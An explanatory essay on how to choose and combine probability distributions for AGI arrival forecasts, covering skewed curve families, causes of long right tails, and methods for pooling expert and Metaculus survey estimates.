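A third percentile estimate can rule out some families of curves, although it doesn't settle the far tail. Ord's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for transformative AI are about 3, 12 and 100 years away. A lognormal curve through the first two gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, which agrees with the "about a 1 in 5 chance" in his *Broad timelines* (2026). But its 90th percentile is 48 years, less than half of his figure. A log-logistic curve has the same problem, because both curves are symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

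At least two distributions match all three numbers. One is a mixture that gives 9% to never and the remaining 91% to a lognormal curve with a median of 10.6 years. Another is the shifted log-logistic, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) suggests for experts who state three percentiles. It has a third parameter that moves the curve's starting point. Fitted to Ord's percentiles, it rules out arrival for almost two years from now and leaves a 1% chance of a wait of nearly 1,200 years or more. The mixture assigns most of the last 10% to transformative AI never arriving, while the shifted log-logistic spreads all of it over later centuries.

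Survey answers can be lopsided too. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked AI researchers and the US public when AI with subjective experience would exist. Among those asked to name years, the researchers' median answers were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%, so the gap between the last two dates was two and a half times the gap between the first two. The public gave the same first two dates but 2075 for the third, which is close to symmetric. Respondents couldn't answer "never", which may have made the late dates earlier. Dreksler and colleagues searched for a curve that matched each person's answers, instead of using the same family of curves for everyone.

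### How much the choice matters

In a LessWrong thread called *What's a good probability distribution family*, one user complained that people typically assume a bell curve such as 2040 plus or minus ten years. They thought the probability of AGI was growing exponentially, and suggested 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. Another user replied that a cumulative probability can't grow exponentially forever, because it can't exceed 100%. The growth rate is also very uncertain, and averaging over many possible rates would be highly unlikely to give 99% by 2040.

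The respondent who gave the most detailed answer called the lognormal "a good first guess" but said its tails are too small at both ends. They listed alternatives, including the log-logistic and the Erlang distribution, which is a gamma curve with a whole-number *k*. Someone else proposed a mixture of lognormals. The first respondent guessed that the best possible forecast, built from separate estimates of hardware, economics and algorithms, would beat a simple family by only about 1 to 2 bits in log score. The log score in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened, so the best forecast would have given the true date about two to four times as much probability.

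The table shows how many bits worse each of the four fitted curves would score than the best of them if AGI arrived after a given wait.

| Arrival after | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.4 | 0.3 | best | 0.1 |
| 8 years | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | best |
| 16 years | best | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 years | 1.7 | 0.1 | best | 0.1 |
| 80 years | 20.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | best |

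Among the three skewed curves, the choice hardly affects the score unless the wait is very long. The normal curve does best at 16 years but loses more than a bit at 3 and at 40. At 80 years it loses 20.5 bits, meaning it gave the true date less than a millionth of the probability that the log-logistic did. The commenter's relaxed view is therefore reasonable for choosing among skewed curves, but not for using the bell curve. The log score is also a limited measure of a forecast's usefulness. Someone deciding whether to plan for a world without AGI in the 2080s cares whether the chance is 1% or 5%, even if the two forecasts would score almost the same in every likely case.

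### When a bell curve will do

A bell curve is acceptable when the uncertainty is small compared with the wait. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, note that the skew of a lognormal curve can be subtle and that small data sets often pass tests for both shapes. They recommend choosing the curve based on the nature of the quantity rather than relying on those tests. According to *Statistical Models in Quality Control for Trace Analysis*, written for chemists, using a lognormal instead of a normal curve to set control chart limits matters more the further the standard deviation rises above roughly 10% of the mean.

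Some AI milestones come close to that threshold. Suppose test scores have risen steadily for years, and a forecaster expects them to reach a target in 20 months, with a standard deviation of 2 months. The 80% interval runs from 17.4 to 22.6 months on a bell curve and from 17.6 to 22.7 on a lognormal with the same median. The intervals differ by less than a week at either end, and the bell curve gives almost no probability to dates in the past. For "2032, give or take five years", by contrast, the standard deviation is about 100% of the wait.

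Even for the test score, the bell curve only covers the case in which the trend continues. A forecaster who thinks the trend has a 10% chance of stalling can give the bell curve 90% of the probability and spread the other 10% over later dates, or reserve some of it for the possibility that the score is never reached.

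## What produces the long right tail

Three forecasters at the AI Futures Project use the same computer model, but their published curves end decades apart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for the full automation of coding, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
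|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other and their medians within about two years, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. These August forecasts are out of date, since all three forecasters moved to earlier dates in November. Still, people who roughly agree about the next few years often disagree widely about the tail. Five causes can make a tail long, and each has a weak point.

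### Distance divided by speed

Suppose AI has to double some measure of ability six more times before it counts as AGI. That takes six years at one doubling a year, three years at two, and two years at three. Slowing from two doublings a year to one adds three years, while speeding up from two to three saves only one year. A forecaster whose uncertainty about speed is symmetric will therefore have a distribution of arrival dates with a longer tail on the late side.

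The August update includes a small model that works this way. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2x, estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and took 20x to mark full automation. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

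| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 2.5 months | 4.2 | 11 months | July 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | 42 months | March 2030 |
| Uplift already 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift only 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The last two rows use real estimates. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, and 1.04x is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards. Using the survey average makes the forecast date 8 months earlier, while using the low end of the study makes it 23 months later.

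The project's full simulation, the AI Futures Model, has many more uncertain inputs. In each run, it draws a random value for each input, simulates AI progress with those values, and records when each milestone arrives. The arrival dates from thousands of runs form a curve. The model multiplies many of the inputs together, which adds to the skew. A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and such a sum tends towards a bell curve.

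Just a few uncertain factors can produce a long right tail when their effects multiply. If four independent factors are each equally likely to halve or double an 8-year wait, the result is half a year (a 1 in 16 chance), 2 years (1 in 4), 8 years (3 in 8), 32 years (1 in 4) or 128 years (1 in 16). The median is still 8 years, but the mean is 19.5.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside AI 2027, gives the inputs to an earlier model. In March 2025, AI could complete software tasks that take humans 15 minutes, with 80% reliability. Lifland guessed that a "superhuman coder" would need to handle tasks that take ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, one month, ten years and 1,200 years are 9.4, 16.3 and 23.2 doublings from 15 minutes, so they are almost evenly spaced. He estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months,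 with an interval from 2.5 to 9. Multiplying the low values gives a wait of 2 years, the middle values 6.1 years and the high values 17.4 years. After further adjustments, the May 2025 version of the model had a median of 2029 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

The weak point of this argument is that the skew depends on which quantity a person is evenly uncertain about, and it isn't obvious which quantity that should be. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 12 months, six doublings take 2, 4 or 6 years, and the skew disappears. Only the middle case has changed from before.

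Measured rates of progress also vary too little to produce a tail that lasts decades. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that time horizons (the length of the tasks AI can complete) historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. At those rates, six doublings take 3.5, 3.0 and 2.2 years. A much longer tail has to come from far slower progress than any measured so far, or from a very long target time horizon, such as Lifland's 1,200 years.

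Forecasters usually choose those extreme values by hand. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has an input for how quickly trained judges can tell real text from a model's. Informed by an internal poll, Epoch AI gave this input a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. It called the input perhaps the most subjective of all.

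### An unknown chance of success

A long tail can also come from a forecast based only on how long people have been trying to build AGI, without considering how AI works. Suppose AGI is either easy, with a 20% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 1% chance, and both seem equally likely. The chance for the first year is 10.5%. If ten years pass without AGI, the probability that it is easy falls from 50% to about 11%, and the chance for the next year falls to 3%. This happens even if nothing about AI research has changed, because the years of failure make the hard case more likely. Each further year without AGI lowers the hazard rate again.

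Laplace's rule of succession extends this to every yearly chance *p* from 0 to 1, treating them all as equally likely at the start. The first line below is the probability of *N* failures in a row, averaged over all values of *p*. The second is the result for *N + n* years divided by the result for *N* years.

```
P(no AGI in N years) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

P(no AGI in n more years, after N without it) = (N + 1)/(N + n + 1)
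```

After N years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). If the count starts after the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which most people treat as the beginning of AI research, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, then N is 70. The chance for 2027 is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The median wait is 71 years, the 75th percentile is 213 years and the 90th is 639. This is the log-logistic curve with *b* = 1, whose tail is so heavy that the mean wait is infinite even if no probability is assigned to AGI never arriving.

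A LessWrong user reached almost the same curve in 2020 from the rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. AI research was then 64 years old, so the chance that AGI would still not have arrived after *t* more years was 64/(64 + t). This gives quartiles of 21, 64 and 192 years. The user combined this curve with a forecast of much earlier arrival for the case in which existing methods would be enough.

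The rule's forecast depends heavily on the start date. Counting from 1956, it now gives quartiles of 23, 70 and 210 years. Counting from 2012, around when the current wave of machine learning began, it gives 5, 14 and 42 years. The rule can also support early dates if it is applied to how long progress has continued instead of how long AGI has failed to arrive. The AI Futures Project cites a version of it, known as Lindy's Law, as a reason to expect the time-horizon trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. That trend began in 2019, so it would run into the 2030s.

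Laplace's rule also gives absurd answers for the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that, under the rule, people at the Dartmouth conference should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, tried to fix this by asking what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

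Davidson replaced the initial 50% with a "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year of trying. He based it on how often other ambitious research efforts succeed, and favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A second number, the "virtual successes", controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success after *N* failures is v/(vX + N). A hundred failures lower an initial estimate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one virtual success. The first row of the table is Laplace's rule.

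| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036, from the end of 2020 | Median wait from the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 65 years |
| 1/100 | 9% | 163 years |
| 1/300 | 4% | 363 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1,063 years |

More realistic starting values make the tail longer. Davidson also counted effort instead of years, so that each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power (compute) behind the largest AI system, was one attempt. Both were growing fast, so many attempts fell before 2036. With the same central assumptions, the 4% rose to 8% for researcher-years and 15% for compute. His overall estimate mixed the three approaches and gave 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. The result was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and only 20% by 2100. The curve flattens partly because he assumed that growth in both kinds of effort would slow after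 2036.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. Epoch AI lists this omission among the framework's main weaknesses, along with the assumption that each attempt has the same chance of success. Very little of what people can see AI do in 2026 would surprise someone who thought AGI was close. The argument still applies to what nobody can observe, such as whether existing methods lack some essential ingredient.

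### Growth that cannot continue

Davidson's curve flattened because effort stopped growing so fast. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument with a much earlier turning point. He attributed the past decade's progress to training compute, which had grown more than fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold every five years. Patel argued that supplies of chips and power, and the share of the economy that training would consume, rule out such growth beyond this decade. After 2030, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements.

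This makes the hazard rate drop partway through the forecast. Suppose the chance of AGI is 12% a year from the start of 2027. The table compares a constant rate with one that drops to 3% at the end of 2030.

| | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% every year | 2032 | 2037 | 2045 |
| 12% to the end of 2030, then 3% | 2036 | 2059 | 2089 |

The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 40% in both cases. The drop moves the median by four or five years and the 90th percentile by more than forty.

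Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown would matter. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and those need compute too. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that one growth rate is proportional to the other:

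```
future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)
```

Under the theory, if compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Horizons increased with compute in roughly the proportion the theory requires, although the relationship flattened a little at the top. They did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

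They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would have completed tasks that take a human one month half the time by 2029. The slowdown moved that date to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, suppose AI makes two doublings a year for three years and one a year after that. Milestones that are 2, 6 and 10 doublings away then take 1, 3 and 7 years, instead of 1, 3 and 5.

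The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and this is the argument's weak point because adding millions of AI researchers might change the result completely. Adding human researchers barely changes it, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

The dates also depend on how much progress happens before the slowdown. Under the old trend, time horizons doubled every seven months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that they were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would reach many more milestones before 2028. The slowdown may also come later than expected. Halstead wrote in August that he expected more AI investment than he had in December, when the project last updated its figures for compute.

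### Delays without matching windfalls

A project expected to take five years can finish at most five years early but fifty years late. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model shows how this asymmetry affects a forecast. It starts when AI can match the best humans on a set of AI research tasks and adds up the time needed to close seven remaining gaps. The table gives Lifland's estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

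| Gap | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 2 | 18 | 144 |
| Large, complex codebases | 0.5 | 3 | 18 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 0.8 | 6 | 45 |
| Several interacting projects | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Specialist skills | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 1 | 6.9 | 48 |
| Anything overlooked | 1 | 5.5 | 30 |
| Total | 6.3 | 42.5 | 295 |

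The total wait is about three years shorter than the sum of the medians if every gap goes well, and 21 years longer if every gap goes badly. All seven gaps are unlikely to go equally well or badly, so these totals are not percentiles of the whole wait, but they show that it can exceed the sum of the medians by much more than it can fall short. The May 2025 version of this model had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095.

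When many independent delays of similar size add up, those that run longer than expected are partly offset by those that run shorter. The total starts to look like a bell curve, so adding more delays doesn't necessarily lengthen the tail. The tail stays long only if one delay could be much larger than the others or if the delays tend to run long together. Both apply here, since longer tasks account for almost half of the bad total, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that difficulty in closing one gap makes difficulty in closing the others more likely.

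Events outside the laboratories can also cause delays. In *Broad timelines*, Ord mentions that by 2035 an investment bubble may have burst and bankrupted the leading AI companies, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Suppose there are four independent disruptions, each with a 15% chance of happening before AGI, and each would delay AGI by five years. The chance of no delay is 52%, so the median delay is zero, but the chance of a delay of ten years or more is 11%. Disruptions also become more likely the longer AGI takes. One with a 3% chance each year has a 9% chance of occurring within three years and a 46% chance within twenty.

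Most disruptions are temporary, though. A recession or a chip shortage might explain why AGI arrives in 2037 instead of 2032, but not why it arrives in 2090, unless such setbacks keep recurring. Unexpected developments can also speed up progress. Halstead mentions rumours of untapped gains in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, which could have pushed progress above its trend in 2026.

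Published curves often leave these delays out. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no pandemic, nuclear war, government slowdown or serious supply disruption. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It had previously been unclear about this, and some of its forecasters had been making different assumptions. Using one of these curves to forecast what will actually happen requires adding the missing delays.

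### Doubt about the whole model

A forecaster can also suspect that their whole way of thinking about AGI is wrong. Suppose someone's main model gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never, but they think there is a 20% chance that the model is badly mistaken, in which case the probability is 85%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 85%, or 25%. About two thirds of that 25% comes from the possibility that the model is badly mistaken, which the forecaster considers unlikely.

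Scott Alexander's curve has the same probability after 2045, and his reasons are similar. In *My AI Opinions*, he allows for the chance that he is wrong about everything and for the views of smart people who expect AI to develop like a normal technology. He also admits to "a naive overapplication of the Nothing Ever Happens heuristic", the habit of betting that dramatic predictions will fail.

The AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance that coding would be fully automated by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a date after 2034.

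Models of this kind are sometimes wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug that had made their median about nine months too early. At the time of AI 2027, Lifland's model had a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and gave 2030 instead. When the project rebuilt the model in December 2025, the typical date moved to the end of 2031, which he felt justified his caution.

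Unknown errors in a model can make its forecast too early or too late. In November 2026, a review by METR implied that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues report that three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. Allowing for unknown errors should therefore raise the probability of very early dates as well as very late ones. There is little time between now and the early dates, so the extra uncertainty mostly lengthens the right tail. But someone who moves the median later in response to every doubt is assuming that the model's dates are too early.

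### The case for a thin tail

Most of these arguments assume that AI research will continue at its current pace or slow down, but it could speed up if AI takes over more of the work. Someone who helped write AI 2027 made this case in a reply to Patel's essay. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human, while the respondent put that milestone at the end of 2028. The respondent expected AI to master coding first, and algorithms to then improve so quickly that advances we might expect in 2032 would arrive in 2028.

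Suppose AGI needs 3, 10 or 20 years of research at today's pace, and automation triples that pace after four years. AGI would then arrive in 3, 6 or 9.3 years. The early date doesn't change, but the gap between the middle and late dates shrinks from ten years to just over three.

The effect is stronger if each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. The next table uses Lifland's three distances from 2025 and his doubling time of 4.5 months. He gave a 45% probability to steady doublings, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% longer.

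| | 9.4 doublings | 16.3 doublings | 23.2 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Steady | 3.5 years | 6.1 years | 8.7 years |
| Each takes 10% more time | 5.4 years | 14.0 years | 30.5 years |

Requiring tasks of 1,200 years instead of ten years adds only four months in the top row, but more than sixteen years in the bottom row. The difference is small in the top row because the intervals between doublings shrink and never total more than 45 months, however many doublings are needed.

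Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI has already reached the top row for software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI that can notice and recover from its mistakes can keep working on a task of almost any length. But judgment is harder to check, and the same piece says AI still makes rather dumb mistakes on many other kinds of work and has trouble recognising them.

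A long tail can also come from habit alone, as with Alexander's "Nothing Ever Happens" or a lognormal input chosen because forecasters usually choose lognormals. Ord thinks everyone should have a curve of roughly the same right-skewed shape, and he shows that forecasters with very different medians already do. Their agreement may reflect good reasoning or shared conventions. Someone who puts a 10% chance on AGI arriving after 2070 should be able to describe what the world looks like in that case and explain why AGI took so long.

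Faster research doesn't remove the whole tail, because the feedback may die out. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, better research judgement alone produced ever-faster doublings in only 38% of simulations. In the typical case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own thinking, since nobody has seen what happens when there is far more research talent than compute to run its experiments. AGI arrives soon if the feedback works, but the wait could still be long if it doesn't, so automation takes probability mainly from the middle of the curve. This can leave a high early peak followed by a thin but very long tail.

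*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists common mistakes, starting with the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, or steady improvement on existing systems. If AGI needs a new kind of idea, improving those systems faster may not produce it.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Waiting to see whether AGI arrives is a poor test in the short run, because the two hazard rates in the 2030 example are identical until the end of that year. Evidence about the causes of the tail can come much sooner.

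One test is whether doubling times are getting shorter. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the recent acceleration came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and would fade once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April he had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also said that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would favour earlier dates, and twofold or less later ones. In August, the project's median estimates put the leading company's current growth rate at five- to sevenfold a year.

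A more direct test is whether AI research speeds up when companies add AI workers faster than they add compute. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, it shouldn't speed up much. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 is evidence against that, and it weakens the case for a long tail based on compute alone. A stronger test will come if compute growth slows while AI workers keep multiplying. Patel's bend in the hazard rate is real if progress then slows in proportion, but not if progress holds up or accelerates.

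The abilities that AI lacks are also worth watching. Kokotajlo considers two limits of current AI especially plausible: it may be poor at learning continually from experience, and it may need far more data than a human to learn the same thing. Patel expects to see a clumsy early version of continual learning well before a good one. If AI research accelerates for several years and these abilities barely improve, it becomes much more believable that AGI needs something new and that it will arrive after 2045.

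None of this evidence concerns a deliberate halt to AI development. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they also urge companies to pause and call for an international agreement to follow. Someone could accept all of their technical arguments, give a 30% chance to a decades-long pause, and have a fatter tail than any of the three August curves.

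## Combining the estimates of many experts

A panel's combined forecast can be wide for two reasons. Each expert may be unsure of the date, or each may be fairly sure while the group disagrees. Take two experts who both use bell curves with a standard deviation of three years, one centred on 2032 and the other on 2052. A curve that gives each of them half the weight has a standard deviation of 10.4 years, and nearly all of it comes from the disagreement:

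```
total variance = average variance within each curve + variance between the centres
     109       =                 9                  +            100
```

One expert with a single wide curve centred on 2042 could have the same total. But the two experts who disagree each give 2042 only about 1 chance in 2,000. They might learn something by asking each other for their reasons, whereas an expert who is unsure has to wait for more evidence.

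Published charts can hide the second kind of spread. The main plots from ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, included a 95% confidence band around the average curve. The band shows how much that average might change with a different sample of researchers, and it is narrow because the sample was large. Adamczewski worries that casual readers may mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. In his reanalysis of the 2023 survey, the middle half of the experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%.

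### Pooling two curves

Two invented experts, Ada and Ben, show what the main pooling methods do. Both forecast the wait for AGI from the start of 2027 with a log-logistic curve whose *b* is 2, so the odds that AGI has arrived quadruple each time the wait doubles. Ada's median wait is 5 years and Ben's is 30.

The first method averages the experts' probabilities that AGI will arrive by each date. Ada gives AGI a 26% chance of arriving within three years and Ben gives it 1%, so the pooled chance is about 14%. The result is an equally weighted mixture of the two curves.

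A second method averages their dates at each percentile. Ada's 10th percentile is 1.7 years away and Ben's is 10, so the pooled 10th percentile is 5.8 years away.

Some researchers recommend a third method, taking the geometric mean of the odds. Ada's odds for the first three years are 0.36 to 1 and Ben's are 0.01 to 1. The square root of their product is 0.06, or a chance of about 6%.

| | 10th percentile (years) | Median | 90th percentile | Within 3 years | Over 100 years |
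|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.7 | 5 | 15 | 26% | 0.2% |
| Ben | 10 | 30 | 90 | 1% | 8.3% |
| Average of probabilities | 2.4 | 12.2 | 61 | 14% | 4.3% |
| Average of dates | 5.8 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 3% | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.1 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 6% | 1.5% |

Averaging the probabilities keeps Ada's early dates and Ben's late ones, so the pooled curve is wider, relative to its median, than either of theirs. The other two methods produce a curve of the same shape between Ada's and Ben's. Someone who thinks that either Ada or Ben is right, but has no idea which, gets the correct answer only by averaging the probabilities. A 50% chance that Ada is right implies at least a 13% chance of AGI within three years, so a pooled forecast of 3% is far too low.

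The last common method takes the median probability for each date. With two experts, the median is the same as the average, so the example needs a third. Suppose Cleo has a median wait of 12 years and a curve of the same shape, so that hers lies between the other two at every date. The pooled curve is then exactly Cleo's, however extreme Ada and Ben are. Taking the median date at each percentile gives the same result, because Cleo is also in the middle at every percentile.

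The methods differ most when someone gives a large probability to AGI never arriving. If Ben decides that AGI is impossible, the median curve doesn't change, and still gives a 1.4% chance that AGI will take more than a hundred years. The average of the three probabilities rises from 3% to 34%. Averaging the dates no longer works, since one of the three dates is infinite at every percentile. The geometric mean of the odds falls to zero for every year, so Ben's certainty overrides everyone else's opinion. Whether a third is too much probability to give to AGI never arriving depends on how credible Ben is, which no formula can determine.

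### What pooling did to the surveys

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, shows that a few very late answers can make an average of dates later. Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 replied.

| Chance that the milestone has been reached | Median year | Mean year | Answered "never" |
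|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

Respondents could name years from 2012 to 5000. If one person changed an answer from 2040 to 5000, the mean for a 50% chance would rise by about 18 years, but the median would barely move. Neither column includes the people who ticked "never". Leaving them out hardly matters for the 50% row, but in the bottom row they were a sixth of the respondents. If "never" counted as later than any named year, the median for that row would fall about 60% of the way through the named years, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway, so 2075 is too early as a summary of the whole group.

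The choice of whom to ask also affected the result. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited AI authors. Because every response counted equally, the AGI conference group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses, had the most weight in the overall median, which was also 2040.

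Averaging the dates would not have worked in the later ESPAI surveys. In the raw answers from the 2023 round, listed by Adamczewski, the median wait for a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the probabilities that their fitted gamma curves gave for each year. An answer of a million years then counts as one person giving a probability near zero, and can't pull the average down any further.

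Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year, used curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, and gave the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight. The first two rows below use the original method. (His figures put the middle date for occupations at 2110, slightly before the published 2116.)

| Question | Pooling method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
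|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The bottom row reaches 80% earlier than either row above it, mostly because it uses the median instead of the average. Combining the answers to both questions can't explain the difference, since any average of the first two curves would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843, and changing the type of curve had very little effect. When answers are averaged, a minority who give low probabilities even for distant centuries can keep the pooled figure below 80% for hundreds of years. They can't hold down the median once most respondents are nearly certain. Similarly, the minority who expect automation soon raise the average in early years but have little effect on the median, so median curves start lower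 as well as finishing higher.

The median can also hide a split. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The average falls between them, at a probability that few people hold. The median falls in the larger cluster, which makes the group look far more confident than it is, and it can move abruptly to the other cluster if a few people change their answers. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or dates.

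Differences between pooling methods can therefore be larger than real changes in opinion. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Using the median instead of the average on a single year's data can move the 80% date by more than either of these changes.

### Expert panels in 2026

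A more recent set of expert dates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, and it also surveys superforecasters and the public. In Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

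- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The question was whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The panel's agreement would settle the forecast, but it might take years to reach, so the date could be later than the system's arrival. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

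A reader who sees only "2050" misses the other 20%. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 puts it back.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall curve crosses 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the median moves to roughly 2057. This calculation treats the group's medians as if they all came from one person. The expert with the median estimate of the chance of AGI before 2100 may be far from the median on the date, and perhaps nobody on the panel believes both 80% and 2050. Finding the panel's real median would require working out each member's overall curve and then pooling the curves.

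Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict much earlier dates. In mid-2026, their median forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036. For a weaker version of general AI, the median was 3 September 2027. About 1,900 people had answered the first question and 1,800 the second.

In late October 2025, a Metaculus page created by the user Anthony (2020) showed a median date of June 2033 for general AI, with quartiles in October 2028 and June 2045. By mid-2026, the lower quartile was less than seven months earlier and the upper quartile was almost nine years earlier, which halved the range between them.

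The median forecasts of LEAP's experts and Metaculus users are about 27 years apart, partly because the two groups were asked about different milestones. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews forecasts, describes the Metaculus definition as too strict because it requires skill with robots, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or have new scientific insights. Metaculus users are also unusually interested in AI, which may make them more likely to expect AGI soon.

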